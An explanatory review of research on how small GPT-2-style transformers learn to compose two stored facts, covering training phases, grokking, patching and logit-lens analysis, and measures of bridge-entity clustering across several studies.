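# How Transformers Learn to Compose Stored Facts: Training Phases and Competing Circuits

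## What is latent fact composition, and how is it studied?

Latent fact composition is the ability of a neural network to combine two stored facts into one answer without writing out the step between them. Suppose a language model has learned from its training text that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. When asked for the birth year of Barack's wife, the model composes these facts latently if it produces "1964" in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), without Michelle's name appearing anywhere in the text. The composition would not be latent if the model first wrote "Barack's wife is Michelle" and then continued from that sentence.

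The example comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, and several later groups have built on their experiment. A single stored link such as (Barack, wife) → Michelle is an atomic fact, or triple. It leads from one entity to another through a relation. A two-hop query chains two such facts:

(e1, r1) → e2 and (e2, r2) → e3, therefore (e1, r1, r2) → e3

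The query contains e1, r1 and r2, and the network must return e3. The middle entity, e2 (Michelle in this example), is called the bridge entity.

A model can answer correctly without composing any facts. If its training text stated the birth year of Barack's wife outright, the model only has to recall that sentence. This is hard to rule out for a large language model, because the training text is vast and often secret. Failures are hard to interpret too. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that large models often have both facts stored but still fail to combine them, and that increasing model size did not reduce the problem. To study the effect of training, they used small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and made-up facts.

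### Four kinds of query from one small graph

A knowledge graph is a set of entities joined by labelled arrows, where each arrow is one atomic fact. An example with seven invented people shows how questions are sorted in the experiments. Dashes mark facts that also serve as steps in two-hop training queries, and dots mark facts that occur in training only on their own.

```
Anna --boss----->  +-------+  --doctor----->  David
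Ben  --aunt----->  | Maria |  --landlord--->  Emma
Carl ..teacher..>  +-------+  ..neighbour..>  Frank
```

The dashed arrows are in-distribution (ID) facts, and the dotted arrows are out-of-distribution (OOD) facts. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) label each set of two-hop queries with two letters, one for each hop in order, using I for an ID fact and O for an OOD fact.

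| Set | Query | First hop | Second hop | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-II | (Ben, aunt, doctor) | ID | ID | David |
| Train-II | (Ben, aunt, landlord) | ID | ID | Emma |
| Train-II | (Anna, boss, landlord) | ID | ID | Emma |
| Test-II | (Anna, boss, doctor) | ID | ID | David |
| Test-OI | (Carl, teacher, doctor) | OOD | ID | David |
| Test-IO | (Anna, boss, neighbour) | ID | OOD | Frank |
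| Test-OO | (Carl, teacher, neighbour) | OOD | OOD | Frank |

Both halves of the Test-II query appeared in training queries. Anna's boss was the first step in the query that led to Emma, and Maria's doctor was the second step in the query that began with Ben's aunt. Only the pairing is new, so a network that has only stored its training answers can't look this one up. Correct answers on Test-II count as in-distribution generalization. The Test-OI query is more demanding because Carl's teacher was never a step in a training query. Correct answers there count as cross-distribution generalization.

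Here, a fact is "out-of-distribution" (OOD) if the network learns it in training but no training question uses it as one of two steps. For example, a trained network correctly answers that Carl's teacher is Maria, though no training question combined that fact with another. In much of machine learning, the term instead means data unlike anything in training. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) likewise describes OOD facts as ones the model observes, but never inside a composition.

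The ID and OOD labels also apply to facts, not entities. Maria appears in both ID and OOD facts, and she is the bridge in all seven queries. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, separate the data by entity instead. They build two separate graphs of 500 entities each and take two-hop training sentences from only one. Their OOD questions therefore use bridge entities that appear in no two-hop training sentence, so their test differs from Test-OO even though both hops are OOD in each.

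### The standard experiment

Wang and colleagues designed the dataset, and Ye and colleagues adapted their published code. Construction starts with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity receives 20 different relations at random, and each relation points to a randomly chosen entity, which gives 40,000 atomic facts. A random 95% of these are ID facts, and the other 5% are OOD facts.

| Part of the dataset | Count | Use |
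|---|---|---|
| ID facts | 38,000 | Training, alone and inside two-hop queries |
| OOD facts | 2,000 | Training, alone only |
| Train-II queries | 273,600 | Training |
| Test-II, Test-OI, Test-IO, Test-OO | 3,000 each | Testing only |

Dividing the 273,600 training queries by the 38,000 ID facts gives the inferred-to-atomic ratio, 7.2. Each ID fact thus comes with about seven two-hop queries, and compositions far outnumber single facts in training. They still do not exhaust the possibilities. Every fact leads to an entity with 20 facts of its own, so the graph holds 800,000 two-hop chains, of which about 722,000 should join two ID facts. Training covers some 38% of those. (The count for Test-OO is puzzling, because a random 5% split should leave only about 2,000 chains of two OOD facts to draw from.)

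Wang and colleagues varied the ratio, while Ye and colleagues held it at 7.2 and varied which facts appear in which role. The two groups also used "OOD" for different tests. Wang and colleagues composed OOD facts only with one another, which corresponds to Test-OO, and they never saw a standard transformer succeed at it. Ye and colleagues added the mixed types, which let them test the two hops separately. They found that networks eventually answer Test-OI queries, but well after Test-II queries.

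Both groups trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, reduced to 8 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and works with vectors of 768 numbers. Both used the AdamW optimizer, which adjusts the network's weights after each batch of examples, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.1. Wang and colleagues used batches of 512 examples and Ye and colleagues used batches of 1,024, so the two studies' training step counts are not directly comparable. Both groups continued training long after training accuracy was nearly perfect, for up to three weeks in Ye and colleagues' study.

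Later experiments use the same basic setup but change details that may matter. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 40,000 facts and the same split, but its network reuses one set of weights across layers. Venuto and Venuto keep the 8 separate layers but run their main experiments on a much smaller graph of 200 entities and 20 relations, with a ratio of 12.6 and weight decay of 0.03.

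### Why random facts?

Each entity and each relation is a single token, the unit in which the network receives its input, and the token has no meaning outside the dataset. The network starts from random weights, so before training it contains no information about token 1,307, whereas a pretrained model already contains a good deal of information about Michelle.

Random links also remove the regularities that allow good guesses about real people. A person's spouse usually lives in the same country, so a model asked for the country of somebody's spouse can usually answer correctly without identifying the spouse. In the random graph, nothing about Anna helps predict who her boss's doctor is. Random facts exclude most shortcuts, but not all. A relation occurs in 200 facts on average, so the second relation alone narrows the answer from 2,000 entities to at most about 200, though a guess among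 those would still be wrong more than 99% of the time.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) shows how much natural facts can affect results. It reports on large models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, that were fine-tuned on invented facts. The models failed to compose two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other natural, so an experimenter who mixed the two kinds could easily draw the wrong conclusion about composition. Training a network only on random triples avoids this problem, but such a network resembles a language model only in its architecture, and results from one may not hold for the other.

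### What the network computes, and how researchers look inside

The query (Anna, boss, doctor) occupies three token positions. The network turns each token into a vector and revises it layer by layer. A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information between positions, and another block of weights transforms the vector at each position separately.

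After the last layer, the network multiplies a hidden state by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits z into probabilities, p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), and the token with the largest logit is the network's answer. For an atomic query, the answer comes from the position of r1, the last input token. For a two-hop query, it comes from the position of r2.

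While training raises the probability of the right answer, weight decay pulls all the weights it covers towards zero. In AdamW, each step updates a weight w by w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·g, where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and g is a rescaled gradient, the direction in which the error grows. With the standard settings, ηλ is one part in 100,000. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient would lose about 63% of its size in 100,000 steps, and these runs can last longer than that. A weight therefore stays large only if gradients from the training examples keep offsetting the decay.

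A circuit is a part of the network's computation that maps inputs to outputs by an identifiable method. Two circuits could answer (Anna, boss, landlord). A memorizing circuit links the three tokens directly to Emma. A generalizing circuit first finds Anna's boss, Maria, and then Maria's landlord, Emma. Both answer training queries correctly, so they can be told apart by accuracy on unseen queries but not by training accuracy. Accuracy on unseen queries may improve very late in training. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this delay on small tables of arithmetic and other operations, and introduced the term "grokking" for generalization that arrives long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect.

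Researchers mostly use two tools to look for the bridge inside the network: the logit lens and patching. The logit lens applies the output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer as if that state came from the last layer. If Maria gets the top score at the position of "boss", the state there encodes her in a readable form. The network may not use that information, so researchers test for use with patching. They replace a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run and check how the output changes. For example, they might take the state at "boss" from the query about Anna and insert it into a query about the doctor of someone else's boss. If the network now outputs "David", the name of Maria's doctor, then the inserted state encoded Maria and the later layers used it.

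### One hidden state, two queries

GPT-2-style networks use causal masking. Attention at any position can read that position and earlier ones, never later ones. At the start, the vector at r1 depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. The first layer adds information from e1, and each further layer again draws only on e1 and r1. The relation r2 stands to the right, so nothing about it can ever reach the position of r1. Writing h for the hidden state at r1 after layer ℓ, one gets, for the same weights and for every layer,

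h_ℓ(e1, r1) = h_ℓ(e1, r1, r2), whatever r2 is.

The state at "boss" is therefore identical in (Anna, boss), (Anna, boss, doctor) and (Anna, boss, landlord), and Ye and colleagues base several of their explanations on this. Training on the atomic fact (Anna, boss) → Maria adjusts the same state that every two-hop query beginning with Anna's boss uses. The same holds for OOD facts. Carl's teacher never occurs in a two-hop training query, but atomic training still shapes the state at "teacher" in (Carl, teacher, doctor).

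No such identity exists for the second hop. In the atomic query (Maria, doctor), Maria is an input token and "doctor" comes right after her. In (Anna, boss, doctor), Maria is absent from the input and "doctor" follows "boss", so the hidden states at "doctor" need not match. Learning who Maria's doctor is as a separate fact therefore does not guarantee that the network can retrieve the answer from an internal representation of Maria.

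The two kinds of query can also use the shared state at r1 differently. For an atomic query, the network has all 8 layers to turn that state into the bridge entity. In a two-hop query, the r2 position has to pick up the bridge through attention, and each layer reads only the previous layer's output, so a bridge that forms in the last layer is too late for r2 to use.

The identity also matters for the choice of training targets. In the standard experiment, only the final answer counts towards the error, so the state at r1 is trained to predict the bridge in atomic queries and has no target of its own in two-hop queries. If the network were trained to predict every token, as language models are, the same state would have two competing targets, the bridge in atomic queries and r2 in two-hop queries. Zhang and Chen compared the two training rules using short sentences with function words between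 the tokens and a network they designed, which runs the same layers twice. When trained on answers alone, the network ended with 99% accuracy on their OOD questions, averaged over six runs. When trained on every token, it peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%.

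## In what order do memorization and generalization appear?

In the standard experiment, a transformer first memorizes its training queries. It then starts to answer unseen pairings of ID facts (Test-II), and later many queries whose first hop is an OOD fact (Test-OI). It has not learned to answer queries whose second hop is an OOD fact, even in the longest runs. The two groups that have observed this whole sequence agree on the order, but the timing is much less certain because few researchers have quantified the boundaries between phases or reported repeated runs.

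### The wait for unseen pairings

Wang and colleagues give the most exact figures for the first part of a training run. After about 14,000 steps, their network had fitted the training data, with over 99% accuracy on both the atomic facts and the two-hop training queries. Until then, its accuracy on Test-II never exceeded 9.2%. In the small graph of seven people, a network at this stage has learned that Anna's boss is Maria and that Maria's doctor is David. It also answers the training query (Anna, boss, landlord) correctly. But it will usually get (Anna, boss, doctor) wrong, even though it has learned both of the facts needed to answer it.

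The researchers kept training on the same examples, and Test-II accuracy kept rising. It came close to 100% after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many as the network had needed to fit its training data. Anyone who had stopped when training accuracy levelled off would probably have concluded that the network could not compose facts.

The training set holds 313,600 examples, so with batches of 512 one pass through the data takes about 610 steps. The network fitted the data in about 23 passes but needed more than 1,100 to master Test-II. During those later passes, it trained only on examples that it already answered almost perfectly.

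Test-II accuracy was only 9.2%, but guessing from the second relation alone would give less than 1%, so the network had probably begun composing some facts while it was still memorizing.

Wang and colleagues also trained larger networks, which needed fewer steps but behaved the same way. When they added entities to the graph and kept the inferred-to-atomic ratio fixed, the number of passes between fitting the training data and answering Test-II hardly changed. In another variation, they gave each entity two tokens, like a first name and a last name, and many entities shared each name. Test-II accuracy rose later when more entities shared a name, but it always rose eventually.

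Accuracy on their OOD test stayed at zero even when they extended training to 2 million steps, nearly three times as long as the network had needed for Test-II.

### A later rise for Test-OI

Ye and colleagues trained the same kind of network but followed all four types of unseen query. They divide the run into three phases:

- **Phase I, memorization.** The network quickly fits the atomic facts and the Train-II queries, and answers very few unseen ones.
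- **Phase II, in-distribution generalization.** Accuracy on Test-II rises, as in the earlier study.
- **Phase III, cross-distribution generalization.** Accuracy on Test-OI rises, more slowly than Test-II did.

Test-IO and Test-OO queries keep failing throughout. By the end of such a run, a network could correctly identify the doctor of Carl's teacher, although no training query used Carl's teacher as a step. It would still fail to identify the neighbour of Anna's boss, Maria, even though it has learned that Maria's neighbour is Frank and can correctly identify the doctor or landlord of Anna's boss.

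Ye and colleagues plot the phases as curves but don't give step counts or final accuracies in the text. The clearest sign that the third phase is slow is that they extended their training limit to three weeks so that cross-distribution generalization would become stable. They found a similar order for three-hop queries and in a larger network, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Test-OI accuracy fluctuated a lot.

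The third phase also depends on the data. When Ye and colleagues reduced the share of ID facts from 95% to 80%, all three phases still appeared. With 50% or 30%, the network reached the second phase and stayed there.

### Why the two studies do not conflict

Wang and colleagues wrote that they never observed OOD generalization. Ye and colleagues present their own result as a challenge to that claim, but the two findings are compatible because the earlier OOD test was Test-OO alone, where both groups found failure. Wang and colleagues had no Test-OI queries, so their 2 million steps of training don't show whether that network could have named the doctor of Carl's teacher.

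One of Wang and colleagues' own measurements suggests that it might have. When the network processed OOD queries, the hidden state at r1 encoded the bridge entity, just as it did for ID queries, so the first hop was working even in queries that the network answered wrongly. They think the second hop failed because nothing in training pushes the later layers, which carry out that hop, to store facts that never served as second hops in training.

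The older conclusion holds in a narrower form. A standard transformer trained on the standard data does not compose two OOD facts, but it can learn to compose an OOD first fact with an in-distribution second fact.

### An independent repetition

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with all four test sets. It used the same data recipe, the same ratio of 7.2 and an 8-layer network of the same width, trained for 3.5 million steps. The network learned in the same order. It soon fitted Train-II, later reached 100% accuracy on Test-II, and then improved on Test-OI. Its accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO stayed almost zero.

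Zhang and colleagues call the improvement on Test-OI "partial" and report an accuracy of over 80%. Their test set has 3,000 of these queries, so the network may still have answered as many as 600 incorrectly after 11 days. They also write that the network generalizes "reliably" on both Test-II and Test-OI, which seems too generous for Test-OI. It is still unclear whether a standard network would eventually reach 100% on Test-OI.

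Their Test-OO set has 1,987 queries, about as many as the graph should contain. This suggests that the figure of 3,000 in Ye and colleagues' dataset description is a mistake.

Much of the large difference between these step counts and those of Wang and colleagues comes from batch size. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 on each of four processors. If each processor handled different examples, as is usual, one step covered 4,096 examples, eight times as many as in the earlier study.

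| Study | Point in training | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Training accuracy passes 99% | 14,000 | 7 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | Saved copy from the memorization phase | 3,000 | 12 million |
| Wang and colleagues | Test-II nearly perfect | about 700,000 | 360 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | Saved copy from the Test-II phase | 100,000 | 410 million |
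| Wang and colleagues | End of the longest run | 2 million | 1 billion |
| Zhang and colleagues | End of the run | 3.5 million | 14 billion |

The match is only rough because the saved copies come from somewhere inside each phase, not from its boundaries. Still, the two runs line up much better by examples than by steps. Neither count measures training progress perfectly, since weight decay shrinks the weights once per step, whatever the batch size. The last two rows also show that the longest run by Wang and colleagues processed about a fourteenth as many examples as the later one. Even with a Test-OI set, they might have stopped too early to see much improvement.

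### A different third stage in recurrent networks

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) also report three stages in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, but their third stage differs from Ye and colleagues' third phase. They studied recurrent-depth transformers, which send the input through the same block of layers several times. Their OOD test, like Wang and colleagues', chains OOD facts with each other, so their third stage is success on Test-OO, which standard networks never reach.

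Their block had four layers, and the graph and training set were the standard size. With one pass through the block, the network is an ordinary 4-layer transformer, and its OOD accuracy stayed at zero. With two passes, the network began to succeed, and more passes made it learn faster, even when measured in hours of computing time. In the four-pass network, OOD accuracy rose only after Test-II accuracy was nearly perfect.

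Kohli and colleagues put this last stage at around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with about 100 for fitting the training set. They also report that the four-pass network converged after about 2,000 epochs and the two-pass network after about 7,000. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the safer conclusion is only that the last stage came after tens of times as many epochs as memorization, perhaps a hundred times as many.

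For comparison, they trained a standard 8-layer transformer and saw only two stages. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' results, since improvement on Test-OI may not show up on a Test-OO curve. The logit lens also showed the bridge entity inside this network on OOD queries that it answered wrongly, which matches Wang and colleagues' finding.

| Study and network | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
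|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, standard | Nearly 100% | – | – | 0% |
| Ye and colleagues, standard | Rises first | Rises later | Fails | Fails |
| Zhang and colleagues, standard | 100% | Over 80% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Kohli and colleagues, standard | Succeeds | – | – | 0% |
| Kohli and colleagues, recurrent | Nearly 100% | – | – | Succeeds last |

A dash marks a type of query that the study did not include in its main tests.

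Wang and colleagues had already seen the recurrent order on a smaller scale. When they made the upper four layers of their network share weights with the lower four, it began to answer Test-OO queries correctly, though it improved on them much more slowly than on Test-II queries. Zhang and colleagues had similar success with the same sharing scheme. Their network reached 84% on Test-OO in their main comparison, although they report 60% elsewhere.

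Changing the training data can have a similar effect without shared weights. Venuto and Venuto kept the standard architecture but added a second copy of every atomic fact with a placeholder token in front, so that its relation was in the same position as r2 in a two-hop query. On their small graph, Test-OO accuracy rose late in training and eventually reached 100%, whereas it stayed near zero with the original data. On a full-size graph, the rise came even later and was incomplete when training ended. Standard networks therefore miss this stage because of both their architecture and their training data, and changing either one can produce it.

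### Where does one phase end and the next begin?

Ye and colleagues describe their phases in words and set no thresholds. They mention only one numerical criterion, in an analysis of Test-II queries. For that analysis, they chose a saved copy of the network from "the early part of Phase II", when Test-OI accuracy was about 50%. This is confusing because the network is supposed to fail on Test-OI queries in Phase II. They may have meant Test-II. If they did mean Test-OI, their second and third phases overlap heavily.

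A definition with thresholds would avoid this. Let T(S, a) be the first training step at which accuracy on a set S reaches the level a and then stays there for some fixed number of steps. The second condition matters in runs where accuracy fluctuates. Memorization is complete at T(train, 99%), the mark that Wang and colleagues used. We can say that a set starts to improve when accuracy reaches 10% and that the network has largely mastered it at 90%. The three phases are then clearly separate if

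T(train, 99%) < T(Test-II, 10%) and T(Test-II, 90%) < T(Test-OI, 10%).

The 10% and 90% marks are arbitrary, but researchers already use similar thresholds for other purposes. For example, Kohli and colleagues waited for 95% accuracy on unseen two-hop queries before adding three-hop queries to the training data.

The main run by Wang and colleagues narrowly passes the first half of this test. Test-II accuracy had peaked at 9.2% by the time memorization was complete, so the two phases would overlap if generalization were counted as starting at 5%. With a higher inferred-to-atomic ratio, they overlap under any reasonable threshold. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on Test-II within 25,000 steps, before its training accuracy had levelled off. The delay between memorization and generalization therefore depends on the training set, and this kind of network can learn to compose facts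 without it.

The second half of the test is harder to apply. Ye and colleagues state that the network fails on Test-OI during Phase II, and Zhang and colleagues place the gains on Test-OI "at a later stage". But neither group gives the step counts needed to tell whether Test-II had already passed 90%.

How sharp the transitions look depends partly on how they are plotted. In the main run by Wang and colleagues, Test-II accuracy took hundreds of thousands of steps to climb from under 10% to nearly 100%. On a linear axis of training steps, memorization would fill the first 2% of the plot and the climb would fill much of the rest. On a logarithmic axis, where each power of ten gets equal space, the same climb would fit into less than two divisions and could look like a sudden jump. Kohli and colleagues call their three stages "sharp", but they smoothed their OOD curves over 100 epochs, so we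 can't tell from those curves how fast the change was.

Measurements inside the network also point to gradual change. Wang and colleagues used patching to track how strongly each hidden state affected the answer, and found that these effects changed smoothly and in one direction as Test-II accuracy rose. But an average over thousands of queries might rise smoothly even if each query switched suddenly from wrong to right, as long as they switched at different times. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to plot individual queries during training.

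The other gap is that we don't know how much these results vary by chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights, and repeating a run with different seeds would measure this variation. Wang and colleagues, Ye and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Venuto and Venuto do not say how many seeds they used. Kohli and colleagues shade their curves to show a standard deviation, but the caption doesn't make clear whether this is variation between runs or within the smoothing window. We therefore can't say whether the model in a second run by Wang and colleagues would have mastered Test-II after 700,000 steps, or after half or twice as many.

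The order has better support than the timing. Memorization came before in-distribution generalization in all four research groups' standard runs at a ratio of 7.2, and in all three runs in which Ye and colleagues changed the share of ID facts. The evidence that Test-OI rises later is much more limited, consisting of a handful of runs by Ye and colleagues and one long run by Zhang and colleagues.

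## How is the clustering of bridge representations measured?

As a network moves through the three phases, its hidden states for the same bridge entity become more alike. Ye and colleagues identified the hidden state that represents the bridge entity in a two-hop query, then used cosine similarity to compare this state across facts that lead to the same entity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

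### Finding the state that carries the bridge

The researchers locate the bridge with a method they call cross-query semantic patching. They take a hidden state from one query, (e1, r1, r2), and place it in an unrelated query, (e5, r6, r7). Patching succeeds if the network then outputs r7(r1(e1)), the entity reached by applying r1 to e1 and then r7 to the result.

Suppose the graph of invented people contains two more facts: Greta's coach is Otto, and Otto's doctor is Hugo. We take the state at "boss" from (Anna, boss, landlord) and insert it at "coach" in (Greta, coach, doctor). Without this change, the network would answer "Emma" to the first query and "Hugo" to the second. If the inserted state represents Maria, the network should now answer "David", because he is Maria's doctor. David is not the answer to either original query, so a state that only carried a memorized answer would not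 produce his name. Each entity has only 20 of the 200 relations, so the test needs pairs of queries for which such an answer exists.

Patching succeeded at r1 in the middle layers, and Ye and colleagues chose layer 5 as the reference point for their other measurements. The middle layers make sense because the lowest layers have not yet combined e1 and r1 into a bridge, and a bridge inserted in the highest layers comes too late for r2 to use. In networks of the same size, Wang and colleagues found that layer 5 separates the layers that retrieve the first fact from those that retrieve the second, and Zhang and colleagues saw the final answer begin to emerge at r2 just after layer 5.

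During memorization, patching success was close to zero at every position and in every layer. This doesn't prove that the states lacked a consistent bridge representation. Patching works only if the inserted state represents Maria and the later layers can retrieve her doctor from it, so it will fail in a network that has not learned the second step, whatever the state contains.

For the later phases, Ye and colleagues report patching with ID-derived states (those produced by ID facts) in Phases II and III, but with OOD-derived states only in Phase III. This omits an important case, OOD-derived states in Phase II. The network can't yet answer questions about the doctor of Carl's teacher in that phase, so the state at "teacher" should also fail when inserted into another query.

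Zhang and colleagues filled this gap by tracking both kinds of state throughout training. They took a training query such as (Ben, aunt, doctor) and replaced the layer-5 state at "aunt" with a state from another fact that leads to Maria, either an ID fact such as (Anna, boss) or an OOD fact such as (Carl, teacher). If the states are interchangeable, the network should still answer "David".

They also replaced the state with random noise, and accuracy fell, which showed that the network was using that position. A memorized answer might already be present at the second relation, so they took that part from another query with a different answer. The network could then reach "David" only through the inserted state.

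Early in training, neither kind of replacement worked well. Success with ID-derived states rose first, together with Test-II accuracy, and success with OOD-derived states rose later, together with Test-OI accuracy.

### Why decoding the entity is a poor signal

Reading the bridge directly from the hidden state with the logit lens is simpler, but it is a poor indicator of whether the network can compose facts. Ye and colleagues could already decode the bridge from 92.1% of ID-derived states during memorization, when the network answered very few unseen queries and patching almost never worked.

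This is because atomic and two-hop queries share the state at r1. Training on the atomic fact about Anna's boss pushes the network to produce "Maria" from this position, whether or not later layers use "Maria" to answer a two-hop query.

Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 300 training queries from a run with an inferred-to-atomic ratio of 9.0. The bridge was already prominent in the layer-5 state at r1 when training accuracy levelled off, and it remained so. But that state had very little effect on the final answer at first, and its effect grew only as the network began to generalize.

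Zhang and colleagues obtained a different result from their saved copy at 3,000 steps, where the correct answer already had a substantial probability at r2 but the bridge had not clearly formed at r1. The disagreement may be partly due to the different measures, because Zhang and colleagues plotted the bridge's probability, which can be low even when the bridge has the highest score among 2,000 candidates. The networks may also have been at different points in memorization. Either way, both studies support the view that the network answers training queries in this phase without relying on the bridge.

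Ye and colleagues also argue that decodability does not track which queries the network can answer. In Phase II, it can answer Test-II queries but not Test-OI queries, yet they claim that the bridge is not much easier to decode from ID-derived states than from OOD-derived ones. Whether that claim is true depends on how they read the states. Immediate probing decodes the state directly, whereas full-run probing lets the remaining layers process it first.

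| Method, Phase II | ID-derived states | OOD-derived states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-run probing | 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3 points |
| Immediate probing | 98.8% | 81.3% | 17.5 points |

The claim fits the full-run figures, but immediate probing shows a clear gap. Full-run probing is also the weaker test. If the remaining layers process the state in its original context, the result at r1 is just the network's answer to the atomic query, so any network that has learned its facts should score close to 100% on both ID and OOD facts.

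Even the less favourable figures still support the broader conclusion that a decodable bridge is not enough for composition. In Phase II, the bridge was directly decodable from about four in five OOD-derived states, yet the network failed on Test-OI.

### A network that stops using a decodable code

Ye and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether a network can compose facts without a decodable bridge. They removed all ID atomic facts from the training data but kept the two-hop training queries and the OOD atomic facts. In the small graph, the training data would omit "Anna's boss is Maria" but include "The landlord of Anna's boss is Emma" and "Carl's teacher is Maria."

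This setup encourages the network to represent entities in a decodable form. The OOD facts train it to output entities from the r1 position, and their answers come from the same set of entities as those of the missing ID facts. If the network represented Anna's boss in that same form while answering two-hop queries, it should also be able to output the boss's name when queried directly.

At first, the network answered some of these unseen atomic queries correctly, but its accuracy on them soon fell while its accuracy on Test-II kept rising. It was getting worse at naming Anna's boss even as it improved on questions that required it to go through her boss. The bridge can therefore become useful for composition while becoming harder to decode.

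Once the ID atomic facts are gone, nothing in the training targets requires the states those facts would have produced to remain decodable, so the representations may drift. The experiment supports this more modest reading rather than Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the network prefers representations that can't be decoded.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they removed only some of the ID atomic facts, the network did learn to answer the missing ones, at about the same time as it began to generalize to Test-II. The remaining facts about Maria apparently kept her representation decodable, and the states for the missing facts moved into the same region.

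Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, found the same dependence on training data in a different task. They trained a GPT-2-style network on two-step functions of arbitrary symbols. When it saw only complete two-step examples, it learned to compose them, but its intermediate states did not match the vocabulary. The states became readable when the researchers used the same function for both steps and added examples of single steps. (The paper describes its readability score inconsistently, but its text and figure caption agree on this conclusion.)

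### Scoring agreement between states

Because decoding is unreliable, Ye and colleagues instead started with a known entity, such as Maria, and checked whether the network represents her consistently when different facts lead to her.

They first plotted the layer-5 states at r1 for one randomly chosen entity, placing states with high cosine similarity close together. In Phase I, the states were scattered. In Phase II, the ID-derived states formed a tight cluster, and in Phase III, the OOD-derived states began to join it.

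To extend this comparison to every entity, they defined two scores. Let I_b be the set of ID-derived states for bridge entity b, and let O_b be the set of OOD-derived states. The centroid of the ID-derived states is their average:

c_b = (1/|I_b|) Σ h, summed over all h in I_b

ID cohesion measures how closely the ID-derived states agree with this centroid, and OOD alignment measures how closely the OOD-derived states agree with the same centroid:

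ID cohesion(b) = (1/|I_b|) Σ cos(h, c_b), summed over all h in I_b

OOD alignment(b) = (1/|O_b|) Σ cos(h, c_b), summed over all h in O_b

Here, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). The overall scores are averages across bridge entities.

For Maria, the centroid would combine the states for Anna's boss and Ben's aunt. ID cohesion would compare each of those states with the centroid, and OOD alignment would compare the state for Carl's teacher with it. More queries about Anna's boss would not add new states, because the state at "boss" is the same in all of them.

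The two scores are computed from very different amounts of data. In the standard dataset, an average of 19 ID facts and one OOD fact lead to each entity. Because the links are random, about 37% of entities should have no OOD fact leading to them, so OOD alignment is undefined for those entities. OOD alignment is more informative as an average over the whole graph than for any one entity.

The two scores also have different baselines, because each ID-derived state contributes to the centroid it is compared with, while OOD-derived states do not. If 19 ID-derived states of equal length pointed in unrelated directions, their average similarity to their own centroid would still be 1/√19, or about 0.23, whereas an unrelated OOD-derived state would score about 0. Small differences between ID cohesion and OOD alignment therefore do not show that ID-derived states are more closely aligned.

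### How the scores move during training

In the standard network, ID cohesion rose steadily as Test-II accuracy improved. OOD alignment began to rise later and followed Test-OI accuracy. In runs with too few ID facts for the network to reach Phase III, both OOD alignment and Test-OI accuracy stayed low.

The link between ID cohesion and Test-II accuracy was weaker in the larger network, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where cohesion levelled off early while accuracy kept rising. OOD alignment remained closely tied to Test-OI accuracy, and the two fluctuated together.

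The results for three-hop queries are less clear. Ye and colleagues write in their main text that ID cohesion stabilized well before the network generalized, but their appendix describes cohesion and accuracy rising together. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so the three-hop experiment is weak evidence for either pattern.

Researchers may want to use cohesion as a progress signal, meaning an internal measurement that tracks the growth of a generalizing method, ideally before test accuracy shows it. In the small network, cohesion gave little advance warning because it rose alongside accuracy. In the larger one, it rose earlier but did not show how much longer the network would need to master Test-II. These curves also can't show whether clustering causes generalization or only accompanies it.

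Neither score compares an entity's bridge state with its state as an input token. Maria's bridge states could match one another perfectly and still look nothing like the state the network forms when "Maria" appears in the input. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in their standard network and found an average cosine similarity of −0.003 between an entity's layer-5 state as the bridge and its layer-1 state as an input token, so the two were essentially unrelated.

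Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested the same relationship with patching. They trained a network on single facts without two-hop queries, then took the state at r1 and inserted it where the bridge token would normally appear in a second atomic query. The network never produced the right answer. This test is stricter than cross-query patching because the inserted state has to work as an input token, while cross-query patching only requires it to work as a bridge in another two-hop query.

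### Why a high similarity can be misleading

States can have a high cosine similarity for reasons unrelated to the bridge entity. Suppose every state in the network is the sum of a vector of length 3, which is the same for all entities, and a noise vector of length 1. The noise is at right angles to the shared vector and to the noise in every other state, as is nearly true of random directions in a space with 768 dimensions. These states contain no information about any entity.

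Each state has length √(3² + 1²) = √10. In the average of many states, the noise nearly cancels out, so the centroid is close to the common vector. The similarity between a state and the centroid is then

9 / (√10 × 3) = 3/√10 ≈ 0.95.

ID cohesion and OOD alignment would therefore both be about 0.95. The network would appear to have formed a tight cluster for each entity, even though a state for Maria would be no closer to Maria's centroid than to Otto's.

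Chang and colleagues use a measure that avoids this error. Their intra-inter cosine gap is the average similarity between states that share an intermediate result, minus the average similarity between states that do not:

gap = mean cos(same intermediate result) − mean cos(different intermediate results)

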